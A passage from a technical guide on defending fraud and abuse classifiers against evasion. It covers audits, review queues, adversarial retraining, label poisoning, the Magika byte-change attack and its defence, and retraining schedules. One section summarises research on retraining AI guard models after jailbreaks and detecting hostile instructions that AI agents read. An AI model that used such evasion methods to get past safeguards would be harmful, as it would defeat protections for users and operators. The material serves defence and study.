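The random share costs $1,000 a day, but it protects the company against errors in its ranking. If attackers found a kind of payment that the company gave an 8% chance of being fraudulent but was fraudulent 40% of the time, strict ranking would leave all 500 of those cases unreviewed every day. The company would lose $20,000 a day until chargebacks revealed the fraud. With the random share, reviewers would find about 57 frauds among these cases on the first day, instead of the expected 11. Some of the random cases should also come from approved payments, as in the audits described earlier.

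Deng (2026) measured how much random checking is worthwhile in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*. In Deng's framework, a company may approve payments automatically only in score ranges where random audits have shown that fraud is rare enough. People review all other payments. On one example day, the company had results from 6,643 audits of low-scoring payments, 85 of which had found fraud. The statistical upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.9%, just below the permitted 2%, so the company could approve payments in that range automatically.

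On the same set of online payments, with results arriving three days late, people reviewed 27.0% of them in total when 5% were audited. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automatic approvals. At 20% and 30%, audits made up most of the reviews, and the total rose to 29.5% and 37.6%. The best rate differed between datasets, and Deng simulated the audits on old data. A company with 10 million payments a day couldn't audit 10% of them, so it would do better to set a fixed number of audits for each slice.

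Past audits can't reveal an attack that began after them. Deng proves that no audit record can guarantee today's fraud rate without an assumption about how fast that rate can change. Allowing for a rise of just 0.05 percentage points a day cut the share of decisions made automatically from 84% to 5%.

### A simulated team under pressure

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates review queues for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. Pix transfers are final within seconds, and in 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. The simulated queue fails open, meaning that a transfer goes through if nobody has reviewed it by then.

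The simulation compared two rules. The fixed rule sends transfers above one score to analysts and blocks those above a higher score. The queue-aware rule has no automatic block and sends fewer transfers to analysts as the queue grows. These are averages over ten simulated runs:

| Analysts | Fixed rule: alerts that expired | Fixed rule: fraud value lost | Queue-aware rule: alerts that expired | Queue-aware rule: fraud value lost |
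|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

With enough analysts, the fixed rule does better than the queue-aware rule because it blocks the worst transfers without using anyone's time. It loses this advantage as the team shrinks. The queue-aware rule appeared to do better with four analysts, but ten further runs didn't confirm this. With five times the normal amount of fraud, which is closer to the conditions of an attack, both rules stopped at most 16% of the fraud value before it left the bank.

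Analysts' schedules mattered as much as their number. When the same total analyst hours were spread evenly over day and night, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. Matching the hours to when transfers arrive cut this to 2%. The company can change the schedule during an incident without hiring anyone.

Zeimarani and colleagues had no data on how fast or how accurately real analysts work. They assumed that analysts take a median of six minutes a case and wrongly refuse 3% of honest transfers. They also assumed that analysts stop 85% of transfers from stolen accounts but only 55% of scams, in which the customer has authorised the payment. Under these assumptions, with six analysts and the fixed rule, analysts accounted for 361 of the 404 honest transfers wrongly refused over 20 days.

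In content moderation, the model learns from reviewers' decisions, but reviewers see only the posts that the system sends them, and a long queue delays this learning. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) proposes an algorithm that weighs these effects against the harm from posts that nobody reviews.

### Do people catch what the model missed?

A study of 126 people by Draganovic and colleagues gives some idea of how convincing evasive inputs can be. Participants saw screenshots of two genuine pages and 18 phishing pages that had got past the stricter threshold of a commercial detector. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a web page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4. A fake Instagram login, shown first, averaged about 4.8, and a crude imitation of Netflix, shown near the end, averaged about 3.

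The 75 participants with a strong interest in computing were only slightly more sceptical than casual users, averaging 3.98 against 4.27, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on the first four phishing pages. People who knew a brand were a little more trusting of its fake pages. The most convincing pages came first, so it's unclear whether participants grew more suspicious or the later pages were easier to spot. Agreeing that a page shows a popular brand is also weaker evidence that someone was deceived than typing in a password.

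Trained reviewers work under better conditions than the participants, who had only a screenshot. Reviewers expect fraud, and they can check the page's address and compare it with the real site. Security analysts had already confirmed that all 18 pages were phishing, but this doesn't measure their accuracy, because any page they wrongly passed as genuine would not have been in the study.

People make many mistakes in spotting fraud even when they expect it. Participants in the study by Yuan and colleagues knew it was about phishing, yet they recognised only 62% of the evasive pages and 51% of ordinary phishing pages. They also mistook about 12% of the genuine pages in the evasive-page group for phishing. If one page in ten in a review queue were phishing, reviewers with that accuracy would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of the pages they flagged. A company should therefore measure its own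 reviewers' accuracy by mixing cases with known answers into their work.

### Helping reviewers decide well

A reviewer needs to see what the victim would see, along with information hidden from the victim. For a phishing page, that means the fully loaded page beside the genuine one, with its real address and any hidden text. For a payment, it means the account's recent history and any other accounts that share its device or delivery address. If the screen shows only the features the classifier used, the tiny purchases in the illustrative campaign may mislead the reviewer just as they misled the classifier.

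Hiding the classifier's score until the reviewer has made a first judgement may also help. In an evasion incident, the attacker has deliberately made the score wrong, and a reviewer who sees "1% fraud" may look less carefully. The reason for the referral, such as a partial match with the campaign's devices, is more useful to show.

A checklist can direct reviewers' attention to details that people do notice. Participants in the 126-person study mentioned squeezed logos and unfamiliar fonts, and the detector's owner worked with the researchers on a list of nine such signs. The list won't help with a perfect copy, where the address matters more.

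Having two people judge a case independently catches more fraud but uses twice the staff time. Suppose each reviewer stops 55% of scams and 3% of honest payments. If either can stop a payment, together they would stop about 80% of scams and 6% of honest payments. The real gain is probably smaller, because two people looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes. The company could reserve double review for account closures and a random 5% of other cases, with a third person to settle disagreements.

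Working faster may not help either. Suppose the fifty reviewers each handled 50 cases a day to cover all 2,500, and the rush reduced the share of frauds they recognise from 85% to 65%. They would catch 286 of the 440 frauds, compared with 340 if they reviewed only the 2,000 highest-ranked cases at the normal pace. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a system that accounts for fatigue when it assigns cases, and tests it on simulated reviewers who become less reliable as they tire.

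In content moderation, the material can harm reviewers. Grouping similar items means people have to look at it less often, because one decision can cover every copy of a version. The many copies of the Christchurch video, for example, were copies of some 800 versions. Reviewers can also work from muted, blurred or black-and-white footage when that is enough to decide. They should be able to move to other queues, and they need access to psychological support.

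### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 20 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), platforms can't leave users' complaints about moderation decisions entirely to software. The text, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the post was neither illegal nor against the platform's terms, or that the user's conduct didn't warrant the penalty. The platform must give the user a reasoned decision and explain the options for redress, including out-of-court settlement.

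Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule doesn't require a person to approve each original removal, and it allows software to sort complaints or suggest an answer.

A strict new filter can create more work for the platform's staff. If it removes 20,000 extra posts a day and users complain about 3% of them, 600 more cases a day need supervision by qualified staff. One wrongly removed post does the platform little harm, so ranking cases by expected loss would put most of these complaints last. Complaints therefore need their own reviewers.

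## Retraining the classifier against the attack

Retraining changes the classifier so that it scores the campaign's payments as fraud and perhaps catches variations that no rule covers. Rules, fallbacks and reviewers only work around the classifier's mistake. Adversarial retraining means training the classifier again on attack inputs with their correct labels. A company can collect these inputs from the incident or generate them.

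### Collected and generated attacks

The simplest method is to add the confirmed attacks to the old training data and retrain as usual. The new model learns to recognize this campaign, but attackers may get past it by slightly changing their method.

Adversarial training tries to anticipate such changes. At each step, a program searches for the alteration that most damages the current model, within limits that the engineers set, and the model then learns from the altered input. As the model changes, so do the alterations that the search finds. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, used a mixing weight, α, to balance original and attacked data. With the search written as a maximum, the goal is

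$$\min_\theta \; (1-\alpha)\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

Here f_θ is the classifier with adjustable weights θ. The loss L is large when the score for input x_i is far from the correct label y_i. S(x_i) is the set of allowed versions of the input, which for an honest payment contains only the payment itself. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 trains the model only on the worst-case versions.

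Suppose, for illustration, that a very simple fraud model starts every payment at 1 point, adds 2 for an unusual device and subtracts 0.8 for each earlier purchase on the account. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−t), turns the total t into a probability of fraud. A fraudulent payment from an unusual device, on an account with one earlier purchase, has a total of 2.2 and a probability of 90%. One training step on this payment goes as follows:

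1. The program searches the allowed alterations. The engineers have allowed up to five extra tiny purchases, and adding all five does the most damage. The total falls to −1.8 and the probability to 14%.
2. The program calculates the loss, which for a fraud is minus the logarithm of the probability. It is 0.11 for the original payment and 1.95 for the altered one. With α = 0.5, the combined loss is 1.03.
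3. The program moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the combined loss. With a step size of 0.1, the deduction for each earlier purchase shrinks from 0.8 to 0.54, and the other two numbers rise by about 0.05.

The altered payment now has a fraud probability of 47% instead of 14%. However, an honest customer with six earlier purchases and a familiar device goes from 2% to 10%, because the model gives less weight to everyone's purchase history. Training on honest payments at the same time would undo part of this change, but probably not all of it. Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs because the model learns to rely less on evidence that is useful but easy to fake.

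With thousands of features, a program can't try every alteration, so it usually follows the model's gradient for several steps. Liu and colleagues tried this on a detector of hostile instructions in text that AI agents read. They also tried a cruder method, in which a language model paraphrased the hostile sentences without searching for the worst case. The paraphrases tended to work somewhat better, perhaps because they were real text, whereas the gradient search changed the numbers that represent a sentence and may have found numbers that no actual sentence produces.

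Training a classifier against one kind of attack may give it no protection against another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports two attacks on a malware detector. A gradient attack on the detector's features always succeeded, and an attack that modified working programs succeeded 13% of the time. Training against the matching attack reduced these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1% respectively. But detectors trained against the gradient attack gained no protection from modified programs, and those trained on modified programs remained fully vulnerable to the gradient attack.

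More adversarial training can also do more harm than good. The 5.1% success rate came from training on modified versions of recent malware only. When Li and colleagues also modified the older malware in the training set, the attack's success rate fell only to 3.2%. Detection of ordinary malware dropped by 32% to 44%, and the training overhead was 76.8 times as large.

### Building the training set

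The payments company's search for the campaign's device settings matched 30,000 approved payments, of which about 90% were fraudulent. Labelling them all as fraud would mislabel about 3,000 legitimate payments, and labelling only the disputed ones as fraud would leave thousands of frauds marked as legitimate. It is safer to train on the payments that a chargeback or an investigator has confirmed, and to leave out the other matches until better evidence arrives. The search also missed an estimated 5,400 frauds, and nobody knows which payments they are. The company can reduce the number it trains on as legitimate by leaving out recent approved payments from the affected category until most chargebacks have come in.

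Campaigns also produce many near-copies. Suppose a phishing group sends 10,000 emails based on 40 templates. If engineers split the emails at random, copies of every template will end up in both the training set and the test set, and a model that has memorised the templates will get a nearly perfect score. The engineers should group the near-copies and put each group entirely on one side of the split. They should also keep only a few emails from each group, because the model can learn an incidental detail, such as one sender's favourite greeting, from too many copies.

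The retraining set needs legitimate inputs that resemble the attack, such as the account of a student who buys two cheap apps and then a laptop. Without them, the model may learn that any account with a few tiny purchases is fraudulent. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor chooses such inputs for a guard model, a classifier that screens the requests sent to an AI model and its replies. When the guard has to learn to block help with gambling, the harmless examples are also about gambling but discourage it. If they were about unrelated subjects, the guard could block the whole topic.

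Generated attacks are useful only if a real attacker could send them. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on Android malware, lists four established criteria for this, and each has an equivalent in payments.

| Criterion | Malware | Payment, for illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker could make the change in practice | A fraudster can add purchases but can't make an account older |
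| Preserved behaviour | The program still does its harm | The goods still reach the fraudster |
| Plausibility | The program looks realistic to a person who inspects it | The shops and amounts make sense together |
| Survives preprocessing | The change is still there after the scanner's usual cleaning | The extra purchases still count under the new calculation |

The last row matters because the company may already have changed its features. If they now exclude very small purchases, the new model will learn nothing from more generated frauds that contain them.

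Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, show what can happen when a simulated attacker can change the data without limits. They trained a small classifier to recognise a spam email that began "Your account has been compromised!" Rewording it to "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." evaded the classifier. A string of meaningless letters evaded it even better, so an unrestricted search would produce the letters, although they would earn a spammer nothing. Training on such nonsense prepares a classifier for attacks that real attackers wouldn't make, and it does worse on real data as a result.

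Their remedy is to require a minimum similarity between the altered email and the original. On a scale where 1 means identical, the reworded email scored 0.992 and the nonsense 0.735, so a limit of 0.9 would allow the first and exclude the second. The right limit depends on how much real attackers change their emails. A company that has both the original and altered versions of some past attacks can measure their similarity. Companies rarely have both versions, and without them must try several limits and compare the results.

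A generator may also find no successful attack because, as *Phantomware* (2026) points out, a detector may recognise every working version of a particular piece of malware. This is good news about the detector, but it means a company with few real samples may not get many generated ones either.

### Keeping old attacks in the data

A model retrained only on the latest campaign may forget earlier ones, and criminals can return to an old method once it works again. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026) measured this with a classifier that detects website attacks in security logs. Its F1 score was 0.905 on the three types of attack it had learned, but fell to 0.465 on three types it had never seen. Nobody had altered these attacks to fool the model, so they were not evasion, but a company that retrains after an evasion faces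 the same choice of whether to include older attacks in the training data.

| Training data | F1 on a new test with all six types | F1 on the three original types |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.596 | 0.905 |
| New data only | 0.695 | Not reported |
| Original and new data | 0.811 | 0.817 |

Keeping the old data more than doubled the improvement on the full test. It didn't weaken the model on the new attacks, where the model scored 0.784, compared with 0.779 when trained on new data alone. The model still became worse at the original three types, partly because they now made up a smaller share of the training set. Alboushy and colleagues suggest giving the older types more weight or reserving a fixed part of every training batch for them. The results come from a laboratory network, and one type made up 93% of the new data, so the effects may be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

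A company can also estimate how the model will handle the next variation by holding out whole families of attacks. Suppose analysts have sorted past frauds into eight families. They train the model eight times, leaving out a different family each time, and measure its recall on the missing family. If the model catches 85% of frauds from families it has seen and 30% from those it hasn't, a new variation will probably get past it. The company can then train the live version on all eight families.

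### Attackers who supply false labels

Spam filters learn partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam, and spammers can open accounts to do the same. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which groups of spammers marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". A filter that learned from these labels would start to let similar messages through. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, doesn't say whether any of the attempts had an effect.

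One remedy is to limit how much any user or network address can contribute to the training data. Suppose honest users send 400,000 reports, with few users sending more than one or two, and a spammer with 200 accounts sends 500 false reports from each. Those 100,000 false reports make up 20% of the total. If the company counts at most five reports per account, the spammer's share falls to about 0.25%, and almost all the honest reports still count. To get back to 20%, the spammer would need 20,000 accounts. That is possible, since criminals buy and sell accounts, but it costs much more. A softer version gives each additional report from the same account a little less weight than the one before.

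Bursztein also recommends that, before release, engineers compare the new model's decisions with the old one's and test the new model on a fixed set of messages with trusted labels. If the new model does much worse on the trusted set, engineers can retrain it without the suspicious reports and see whether the problem disappears. A slow campaign that shifts the model only slightly with each version may pass the comparison with the previous model, so the trusted set should stay the same across versions, apart from additions.

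Attackers can also file false reports against honest people. Bursztein describes some who reported competitors' content as abusive, and advises companies to check reports against other evidence before penalising anyone. Payment labels need the same caution, because appeals and chargebacks can also be wrong.

### Retraining from a few examples

Label delay can leave a company with only a few confirmed attacks when it most needs a new model. Developers of guard models for AI systems face the same shortage after someone discovers a new jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a harmful answer past a model's safeguards. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a guard model could learn from one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods.

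They asked a language model to write 1,000 variants of each example that kept its style but asked for different harmful things. They trained the guard on these variants together with ordinary requests, and set its threshold so that it refused ordinary requests about as often as before. On average, the success rate of the same six methods fell by 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for modified versions that the guard had never seen, such as one that used a different code.

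When the classifier was retrained with the full number of variants, the attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time across both test sets, compared with 12% when it was retrained on only the original examples, repeated many times. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. The rules cut the success rate of the original methods more than fifteenfold but were much weaker against the modified versions. This is a reason to retrain even when a quick rule seems to have stopped an attack.

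The researchers assumed that the company could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, so the experiment leaves out the time needed to discover them. They also made the modified versions themselves, and they warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design methods to defeat it. Responding after the fact makes most sense when a single failure does little harm. One fraudulent payment costs about $100 in the illustrative example, but one dangerous answer from an AI model might do far more damage.

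Sangfor has used a similar method in a commercial product since April 2026. Its staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, roughly half of them harmless, and software checks the labels against a description of the threat. The system also runs the current guard on the new samples to see whether it blocks too much or too little. If the guard blocks almost everything on an unfamiliar topic, for example, the system trains it more heavily on harmless requests. Training became less effective when the researchers reversed this adjustment.

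Ming and colleagues report that the guard adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. These are a company's figures for its own product. The process starts only after somebody has confirmed the threat, and customer complaints revealed many of the harmful topics the guard had missed.

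Automatic detection can find some threats sooner. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that retrains on requests that its out-of-distribution detector flags. The guard reached its best performance after a median of two updates, though some attacks required up to 38, and it retained most of its earlier training. It can't retrain on attacks the detector misses.

The method may be harder to apply to payments because an invented purchase history has no true label, whereas a person can read a generated jailbreak and judge whether it is harmful. The payments company would do better to take confirmed frauds and alter only what the fraudsters can alter, such as the number, size and timing of the earlier purchases, so that each label still comes from a real chargeback.

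### Gmail's file router

Gmail uses Magika, a small neural network, to identify an attachment's type so it can send the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner poorly suited to PDFs. Google had published the same version of the model that Gmail was running, so anyone could study an exact copy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, describes an attack on the model and compares several ways to protect it.

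Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from its beginning, middle and end. Researchers used the model's gradient to choose which of these bytes to change. When they ignored whether the files would still open, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of 1,130 test files. They then changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, in seven common formats including PDF and Word documents, and thirteen bytes were enough to cause misclassification in 90% of cases.

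These rates measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware reached an inbox. With permission from the Gmail team, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. They chose a file that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, and they had to remove its ".pdf" extension because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. The altered file still opened in a PDF viewer on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the extension first, and many people would be wary of a file without one. The test shows that the whole system could fail under certain conditions, but not how often it would.

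The simplest defence was to keep the published model public and run a private copy trained from a new random start. Changing ten bytes to fool one copy still fooled another 35% of the time, because the copies were trained on similar data and shared many weaknesses. Attackers could also train several copies and look for changes that fooled all of them, which brought the success rate close to that of a direct attack. A company that only retrains on the same data is therefore likely to remain vulnerable to many of the same attacks.

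Having the classifier read different, secret parts of each file helped more at first, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 models with guessed positions could raise the attack's success rate above 90%. Attackers could also narrow down the positions by sending test files and watching the results.

The researchers then tried adversarial training, with a limit on how many bytes each generated attack could change. Without this training, the model identified 99% of unaltered files correctly. Training against changes of up to ten bytes reduced this to 97%, and a limit of 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. The training helped against small alterations, but attackers' success rates approached 100% once they changed more bytes than the limit. The researchers didn't pursue this defence further because stronger training reduced accuracy too much and a determined attacker could train substitute models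 in the same way.

The defence Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the model. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies at least ten. The private model is trained on files scrambled with a secret key. One round leaves enough of the pattern for the model to recognise file types, but an attacker without the key can't easily predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. More rounds hid too much of the pattern and made the model less accurate. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

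To test the defence, the researchers gave the attacker 512 models, each trained with a different key, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even attacks that changed 50 bytes fooled the protected model only 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

| Defence | Result against a transfer attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes | Attackers can train more copies |
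| Secret byte positions | Above 90% success for a well-resourced attacker | Attackers can guess or test the positions |
| Adversarial training | Helps up to the training limit | Accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, then below 90% |
| Secret scrambling | 20% success with 50 changed bytes | Fails if the attacker obtains the key and model |

The scrambling removes the advantage attackers gained from the published model, but it doesn't make the private model robust. Attackers who can send enough files to the live system may succeed without a copy of it, and changing many bytes at random still causes some errors. The method may also work unusually well for file types, because a PDF and a program look very different even after light scrambling. The researchers don't know whether it would work on subtler patterns, such as those that often distinguish fraudulent payments from honest ones.

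### The case against robust models

Adversarial training is the usual way to build a robust model, which is one that an attacker can't easily fool by altering inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should spend their money elsewhere. They say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, that the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and that most companies face few such attacks.

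They compare the two models with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else, and that all errors cost the same. The error rates are then equal when

$$(1-p)(1-A) + p \;=\; 1-A+z$$

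which simplifies to z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. The assumptions favour the robust model, and the calculation leaves out the cost of training it.

Missed frauds and wrongly blocked payments cost the illustrative payments company different amounts, so it is easier to compare them in dollars. The campaign's successful frauds cost $270,000 a day. If wrongly blocking an honest customer costs $20, a robust model that stopped all the frauds would break even at 13,500 extra wrongly blocked payments a day, or about 0.14% of all payments. But changing how the company counts tiny purchases already stops 2,300 of the 2,700 frauds. The remaining 400 cost $40,000 a day, which lowers the break-even point to 2,000 wrongly blocked payments, or 0.02%. Making Magika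 withstand changes of ten bytes reduced its accuracy by two percentage points. A similar loss across 10 million daily payments would mean 200,000 more errors a day, which would cost $4 million at $20 each.

Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper controls, such as requiring customers to register with a credit card, adding hand-written rules and checking random samples of decisions. They argue that in the Chinese tax-invoice fraud, the tax office could have registered people in person and given them a cryptographic key, which would have made a false face useless. They also suggest retraining regularly so that attacks stop working. Judging by the Magika results, this would help only in part, since an attacker who can send many files may be content if one in three gets through.

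Their advice applies least to the kinds of organization most likely to suffer evasion. They make exceptions for governments, financial institutions such as banks, and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They also consider robust methods one of the few workable answers to the Cylance bypass, because attackers could study that product on their own computers for as long as they liked.

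The calculation also treats p as fixed, but criminals send more attacks when they find a method that works. If the payments company left the gap open and the group sent ten times as many payments, the daily loss would be about $2.7 million, and a less accurate model might be worth having.

A company can also use a robust model for only part of its traffic. In the affected category, losing two percentage points of accuracy would cause about 1,000 extra errors a day, which would cost $20,000. The model would pay for itself if it stopped more than half of the remaining 400 frauds, although the group might then move to another category. Retraining on collected attacks costs little more than a routine update, so the company can do that first and see how many frauds are left before it pays for adversarial training.

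## Scheduling, testing and releasing the new model

Attackers look for a way around each new model, so a company facing determined fraudsters has to retrain repeatedly. How often it should retrain depends on what a release costs and how fast losses grow between releases.

### Calendar, trigger or continuous retraining

The simplest schedule is a fixed one, such as a new model every month. Staff can plan the labelling and testing, but the timing doesn't depend on what attackers are doing. A company can instead retrain when a measure such as projected losses in one merchant category crosses a limit. This allows a faster response to an attack, provided the company can detect it. Continuous retraining updates the model whenever new labels arrive. It leaves the least time to check those labels, so spammers who mark their own messages as "not spam" can influence the model sooner.

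A simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose a new model stops the attackers completely on the day of its release, and they then adapt at a steady pace, so that the daily loss grows by g each day. After t days the company is losing gt a day, and over a cycle of T days the losses add up to gT²/2. If each release costs C in labelling, computing, testing and staff time, the average daily cost is

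$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}$$

Frequent releases make the first term large, and rare releases make the second one large. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + g/2, equals zero, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{g}}$$

If a release costs $40,000 and the daily loss grows by $5,000 each day, the best interval between releases is √16, or four days.

| Days between releases | Release cost per day | Average daily loss from adaptation | Total per day |
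|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 7 | $5,700 | $17,500 | $23,200 |
| 30 | $1,300 | $75,000 | $76,300 |

A weekly cycle costs only 16% more than the best one and is easier to staff, so rough estimates of C and g are good enough. A monthly cycle costs almost four times as much as the best one.

The same calculation shows that, at the best interval, the losses from adaptation since the last release add up to exactly the cost of a release, C. The company can therefore start a release whenever these losses reach C. Here, they reach $40,000 after four days. If the attackers slowed down and the daily loss grew by only $100 a day, the company would wait about 28 days.

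Automation lowers C, which favors more frequent retraining, but C should also include the risk of a bad release. At $400 a release, the formula gives a best interval of about ten hours. If one release in 50 wrongly blocks enough customers to cost $500,000, that risk adds $10,000 to the average cost of a release, and the best interval rises to about two days. Better tests make bad releases rarer, so a company that tests well can release more often.

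### Delays and attackers who react

The formula assumes that a new model is up to date when it goes live. Suppose labels take a week to arrive and testing takes three days. The model is then ten days behind the attackers at release, so the daily loss starts at $50,000 instead of zero, and the average daily cost rises from $20,000 to $70,000.

The best interval is still four days, because the extra $50,000 is the same however often the company releases. Each day cut from the label delay or testing saves $5,000 a day. Getting labels three days sooner, for instance by auditing suspicious payments instead of waiting for chargebacks, would save $15,000 a day, while moving from weekly releases to one every four days would save only $3,200 a day.

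Attackers may also react to each release instead of adapting at a steady pace. Suppose the campaign's remaining frauds cost $40,000 a day, and the group needs only half a day to get around each new model. Each release would then cost $40,000 and prevent $20,000 in losses, so releasing more often would lose money faster. The company would do better to change something that takes the attackers longer to work around, such as the information the model relies on.

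### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how much a defender gains from each round of retraining. Its classifiers identify the application behind an encrypted internet connection from the first 30 packets, the small units in which computers send data. The study is about censorship, so the evaders are users trying to reach a blocked service. They succeed if the classifier mistakes their traffic for one particular permitted application.

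In each round, the researchers trained a new evasion program against the current classifier. They then retrained the classifier from scratch on its original data plus an equal amount of the altered traffic, correctly labelled. The table shows how often each new evasion program succeeded.

| Times the classifier had been retrained | Success rate of a new attack | Reduction from the previous round |
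|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 points |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 points |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 points |

Each retraining lowered the evasion success rate by a little more than half as much as the one before. If that pattern continued, the rate would level off just under 40%. Retraining worked better against weaker evasion methods. The success rates of two such methods fell from about 60% at the start to about 17% after four rounds.

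Each retraining gains less than the last, which limits how many releases are worth paying for. If retraining reduced the payments company's remaining cost of $40,000 a day in the same proportions, the first release would save about $9,500 a day and pay for itself in just over four days. The fourth would save about $1,600 a day and take 25 days to do so, by which time the attackers would probably have adapted again.

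The success rates are upper limits. The evasion program had access to all 30 packets before altering the first, which is impossible on a live connection. When it had to alter each packet before receiving the next, it succeeded 33.2% of the time on the same kind of traffic and 5.6% on mobile traffic, even though nobody had retrained the classifier. The retraining was also weaker than it could have been, because each new classifier learned only from the latest round of attacks.

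Letting the classifier read more packets worked as well as four rounds of retraining. The evasion program's success rate fell from 82.4% to 43.6% when the classifier read 50 packets instead of 30, and to 26.1% when it read 100. Accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed high. However, the evasion program still altered only the first 30 packets, so an attacker who knew about the change might reverse some of the drop. A payments company could do something similar by watching a new account for longer before it allows expensive goods to ship.

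Removing the features that the evaders could change harmed the classifier's performance on unaltered traffic much more. Without packet sizes, the evaders' success rate fell to 42.3%, but the classifier's F1 score on unaltered traffic fell from 97.2% to 62.1%.

### Release gates

A release gate is a test that a new model must pass before it gets more influence over live decisions. The limits below are examples. A company would set its own before training starts, so that nobody relaxes them under pressure.

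| Gate | Condition for passing, for illustration |
|---|---|
| Known attacks | The model blocks 90% of the campaign's confirmed frauds that engineers kept out of training, and does no worse than the current model on any older campaign |
| Held-out attack families | Recall on families left out of training is at least as high as the current model's |
| Fresh attack | Testers with two days and the same means as the fraudsters succeed at most half as often as they do against the current model |
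| Clean accuracy by slice | The false positive rate rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any large slice |
| Shadow test | The extra payments it would block include enough fraud to justify the lost customers |
| Small share of traffic | Customers handled by the new model complain and abandon purchases about as often as the rest |
| Automatic rollback | In a rehearsal, the system restores the old version within ten minutes |

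The fresh attack matters because a model can learn every known example and still be easy to evade in another way. In the traffic experiments, the second evasion program succeeded 62.8% of the time against a classifier that had just trained on the first program's output. Testers should have the same time and number of attempts against the old and new models, because otherwise the comparison means little.

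An overall false positive rate can hide serious damage to one group of customers. Suppose a new model wrongly blocks 5% of honest payments in the affected category instead of 0.2%. In a category with 50,000 honest payments a day, that adds 2,400 blocked payments a day, but the company-wide rate rises only from 0.20% to 0.22%. Engineers should check the rate separately for each category, country and large merchant.

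A shadow test runs the new model on live traffic without acting on its output, so it can reveal problems that stored data don't contain. Analysts should focus on the payments that only the new model would block. If a missed fraud costs $100 and a wrongly blocked customer costs $20, these extra blocks save money when more than one in six is a fraud, so analysts would need to find at least 34 frauds in a sample of 200. The test should include a weekend. It can't show how customers or attackers will react once the model starts blocking payments.

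The company can observe those reactions by sending the new model 1% of payments, then 10%, then half. At 1%, the model would handle 100,000 payments a day, of which the company normally blocks about 280. If the new model doubled the number of false positives, it would block about 480. After three hours, it would have blocked about 60 payments instead of 35, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance. As with randomly chosen ensembles, all payments from one card should go to the same model.

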